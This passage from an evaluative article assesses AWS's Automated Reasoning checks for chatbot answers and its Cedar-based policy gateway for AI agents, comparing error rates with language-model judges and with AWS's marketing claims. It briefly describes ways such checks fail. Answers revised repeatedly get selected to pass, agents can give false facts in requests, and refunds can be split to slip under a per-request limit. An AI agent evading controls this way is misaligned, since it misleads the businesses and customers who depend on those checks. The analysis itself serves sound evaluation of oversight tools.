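The obvious alternative is to give a language model the policy document and ask it whether the answer is right. An and colleagues tested several such judges and some other methods on the same items. The share of wrong approvals below follows from their counts:

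| Method | Soundness rate | Valid answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, 3 of 3 translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, 2 of 3 agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 97.9% | 35.4% | 8.0% |
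| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| LINC, an earlier system with a logical prover | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |

Only Amazon's service and LINC met the researchers' 99% target. LINC reached no verdict in 696 of its 1,689 runs because it couldn't formalize the question and answer.

With extended thinking, Sonnet 4.5 approved 622 valid answers, nearly four times as many as Amazon's service. Its approvals were wrong 7.3% of the time, against 5.6% for the service, but with so few mistakes that difference could easily be chance. Sonnet's soundness rate is lower mainly because it approved far more answers. These figures don't measure one advantage of the service's logical checks, which is that they return the translation, the relevant rules and sometimes a counterexample for a person to inspect.

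In a separate experiment, when three judges read the extracted rules instead of the document, their soundness rate rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, but they approved somewhat fewer valid answers.

### How a wrong translation gets approved

The ten wrong approvals probably came from translation errors rather than from the solver. A model may have mistranslated part of the policy, or all three models may have mistranslated an answer in the same way. A few could instead be mistakes in the answer key, since removing a condition doesn't always make an answer wrong. The researchers list ambiguous pronouns, unstated time limits, numerical tables and cross-references among the possible sources of translation errors.

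Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169. This requirement can't filter out a mistake that all the models share.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), five of whose eight members are at AWS, studied this problem more directly in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*. They point out that a translation can swap "more than" for "less than" and still get the same verdict from the solver as a correct one. They collected 950 translations by language models, 260 of which had the right verdict but the wrong meaning, and measured how often each method ranked a correct translation above a faulty one. Looking only at the verdict scored 50%, the same as guessing. Checking whether five attempts agreed scored 86%, and a model they trained for the task scored 96%. On a related set of 488 translations, translating back into English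 scored 58%. These results don't measure Amazon's service, which uses a solver to compare different models' translations, but they suggest that agreement is useful evidence, though far from proof.

Some mistranslations are easier to notice because they produce a contradiction. An and colleagues had their service formalize Ryanair's refund policy. Near the start, the policy denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel although their flight operated, but it later lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The model turned both passages into rules without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly answered that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, the rules contradicted each other and the service returned Impossible.

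### Vetting the policy and revising the answers

The Ryanair policy also shows how much vetting can help. The researchers tested the service on 62 statements and answers, before and after a person had revised the rules:

| | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvetted policy | 11 | 2 | 25.0% |
| Vetted policy | 20 | 0 | 45.5% |

The revision took several hours, partly because it required deciding what the airline meant. The policy offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but does not make clear whether a passenger who travels anyway can claim it.

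The improvement is plausible, but the test is too small to show perfect reliability. If one in ten approvals were wrong, all 20 would still be correct about 12% of the time. Only about a third of the tests were new to the person revising the rules.

The other way to get more approvals is to change the answers. When the service doesn't approve an answer, a language model can use the feedback to rewrite the answer. In the park example, it could add that the visitor needs to buy 15 credits. With vetted policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of answers that the service marked Valid from 9% to 46%.

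On the ConditionalQA items, where nobody had vetted the policies, ten rounds of revision raised the share only from 10.5% to 23.6%. Other judges also graded the revised answers. The reported figures imply that the three language-model judges rejected about 43% of the revised answers that the service approved, and that another method rejected about 26%. Those judges reject many correct answers, so this doesn't show that the approvals were wrong. But it is a reason for caution, because repeated revision selects for answers that pass the check, including wrong ones. The service did well on the 14 unanswerable questions, approving only one revised answer in the end, compared with nine for the three judges and all 14 for each of the other methods.

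### Amazon's case for refusing so often

An and colleagues argue that a low approval rate is acceptable in regulated industries. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells customers that they qualify for an interest-free loan, the mistake does harm and can affect thousands of people. Withholding approval from a chatbot's answer does much less harm, since the chatbot can revise the answer or pass the question to an employee. An and colleagues chose the soundness rate because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval.

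That is a reasonable question for the bank, but the person receiving the loan advice needs to know what share of approvals are wrong, which was 5.6% in the main test. The bank also needs that number if it plans to stop reviewing approved answers. Without vetting or revision, the service reduces reviews only modestly, because it approved just 179 of 1,689 answers and a person or another system would have had to handle the other 89%. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

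### "Up to 99% accuracy"

AWS's public claims have been much stronger than its researchers' results. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate, and wrote that such tools don't guess or predict accuracy. When it released the service in August 2025, AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeated the figure in a June announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), which also offers "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing".

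AWS doesn't define accuracy in these announcements. "Detecting correct responses" most naturally means the share of correct responses that the service recognises, which was 14.9% at the strictest setting. Accuracy in the usual statistical sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The 99% is closest to the soundness rate, although AWS may have based its claim on other tests. A later AWS blog post, which survives as HKU SPACE AI Hub's copy, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the 99% figure to "unambiguous translations", but the August announcement it cites has no such limit.

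The proof covers only the step from the formal rules and premises to the formal conclusion. Language models handle the other steps, and their output is as uncertain here as elsewhere. *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks*, which AWS published at launch, gives an example. If a policy has a variable for people who work more than 20 hours a week, the service may not connect it with a user who writes "I'm a full-time employee" unless somebody adds that phrase to the variable's description.

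AWS's technical documentation is more careful than its announcements. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that a Valid verdict covers only what the policy's variables capture. Its example is a student who claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may approve the claim.

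According to the documentation, the service only detects problems. It returns its findings to the customer's application, and the customer's developers decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user a question. An application that ignores the findings will still show answers marked Invalid. The service does not detect irrelevant answers or attempts to manipulate the chatbot, and AWS recommends its other filters for these.

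### Cedar policies for agents

AWS has a stricter control for AI agents, which use software tools to do things such as issue refunds. A gateway outside the agent's code receives the agent's requests and blocks any that the customer's policies don't allow. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the control's general release to March.

Customers' policies are in Cedar, a language for deciding who may do what. Cedar has two kinds of rule, `permit` and `forbid`. It allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does, and denies everything else. Amazon uses the example of blocking refunds above $1,000, which in simplified form could look like this:

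```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 1000 };
```

If the agent requests a refund of $1,200, both rules match and the gateway blocks it. A tool call already has a field for the amount, so no language model has to interpret the request. The check therefore gives the same answer every time, takes milliseconds, and avoids the risk of three models agreeing on the same misreading.

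Translation can still go wrong when somebody writes the policy. AWS lets customers describe a rule in English and have it converted to Cedar. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model does this on its own, but didn't test Amazon's converter. In 200 cases with a known correct policy, the model's policy allowed exactly the right requests 66% of the time. The paper's own system got 89% right. In that system, a reviewer, either a person or another model, first approves small pieces of the intended meaning, and a solver then compares the finished policy with them.

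In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician uses an app to share an unreleased album with her band. If the policy checks only whether a user's role is "band member", members of any band can download the album. The researchers note that no later check can catch this, because every later check uses the same definition of a member.

Cedar also cannot verify the facts in a request. If an agent falsely gives damaged goods as the reason for a refund, a rule that allows refunds for damaged goods will let the request through. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a system that checks tool calls with procedures proved correct in Lean, states the same limit. Its guarantees hold relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs. A rule about single requests also won't stop an agent from issuing two refunds of $900. By August 2026 AWS had documentation on "temporal policies" (cited in *If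 Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, 2026), which presumably address such sequences.

In December 2026, AWS brought the two approaches closer together with Greenlight, a new service still in preview. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts rules from a company's documents and logs, and automated reasoning then flags rules that conflict. Before approving a rule, people can see which past requests it would have blocked. This should help with weak rules as well as strict ones, since a request that the rule should have blocked but wouldn't have is easier to recognise than a gap in a formula.

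### Nobody outside Amazon has published a test

There appears to be no independent test of Automated Reasoning checks or of AgentCore's policies. Outsiders can't repeat Amazon's main experiment exactly because the company hasn't released its altered version of ConditionalQA. Its researchers concede that errors introduced by a fixed procedure may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026) that customers who get both their agents and the agents' security controls from one provider still need ways to test whether the controls work.

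A customer can run a basic test of the chatbot service without Amazon's data by having it check a few hundred real answers from the customer's own chatbot, asking an expert to mark each answer right or wrong, and counting the approved answers that the expert marked wrong. The sample has to be large because approvals are rare. At the approval and error rates in Amazon's unvetted test, the service would approve only about 53 of 500 answers, and about three of those 53 would be wrong.
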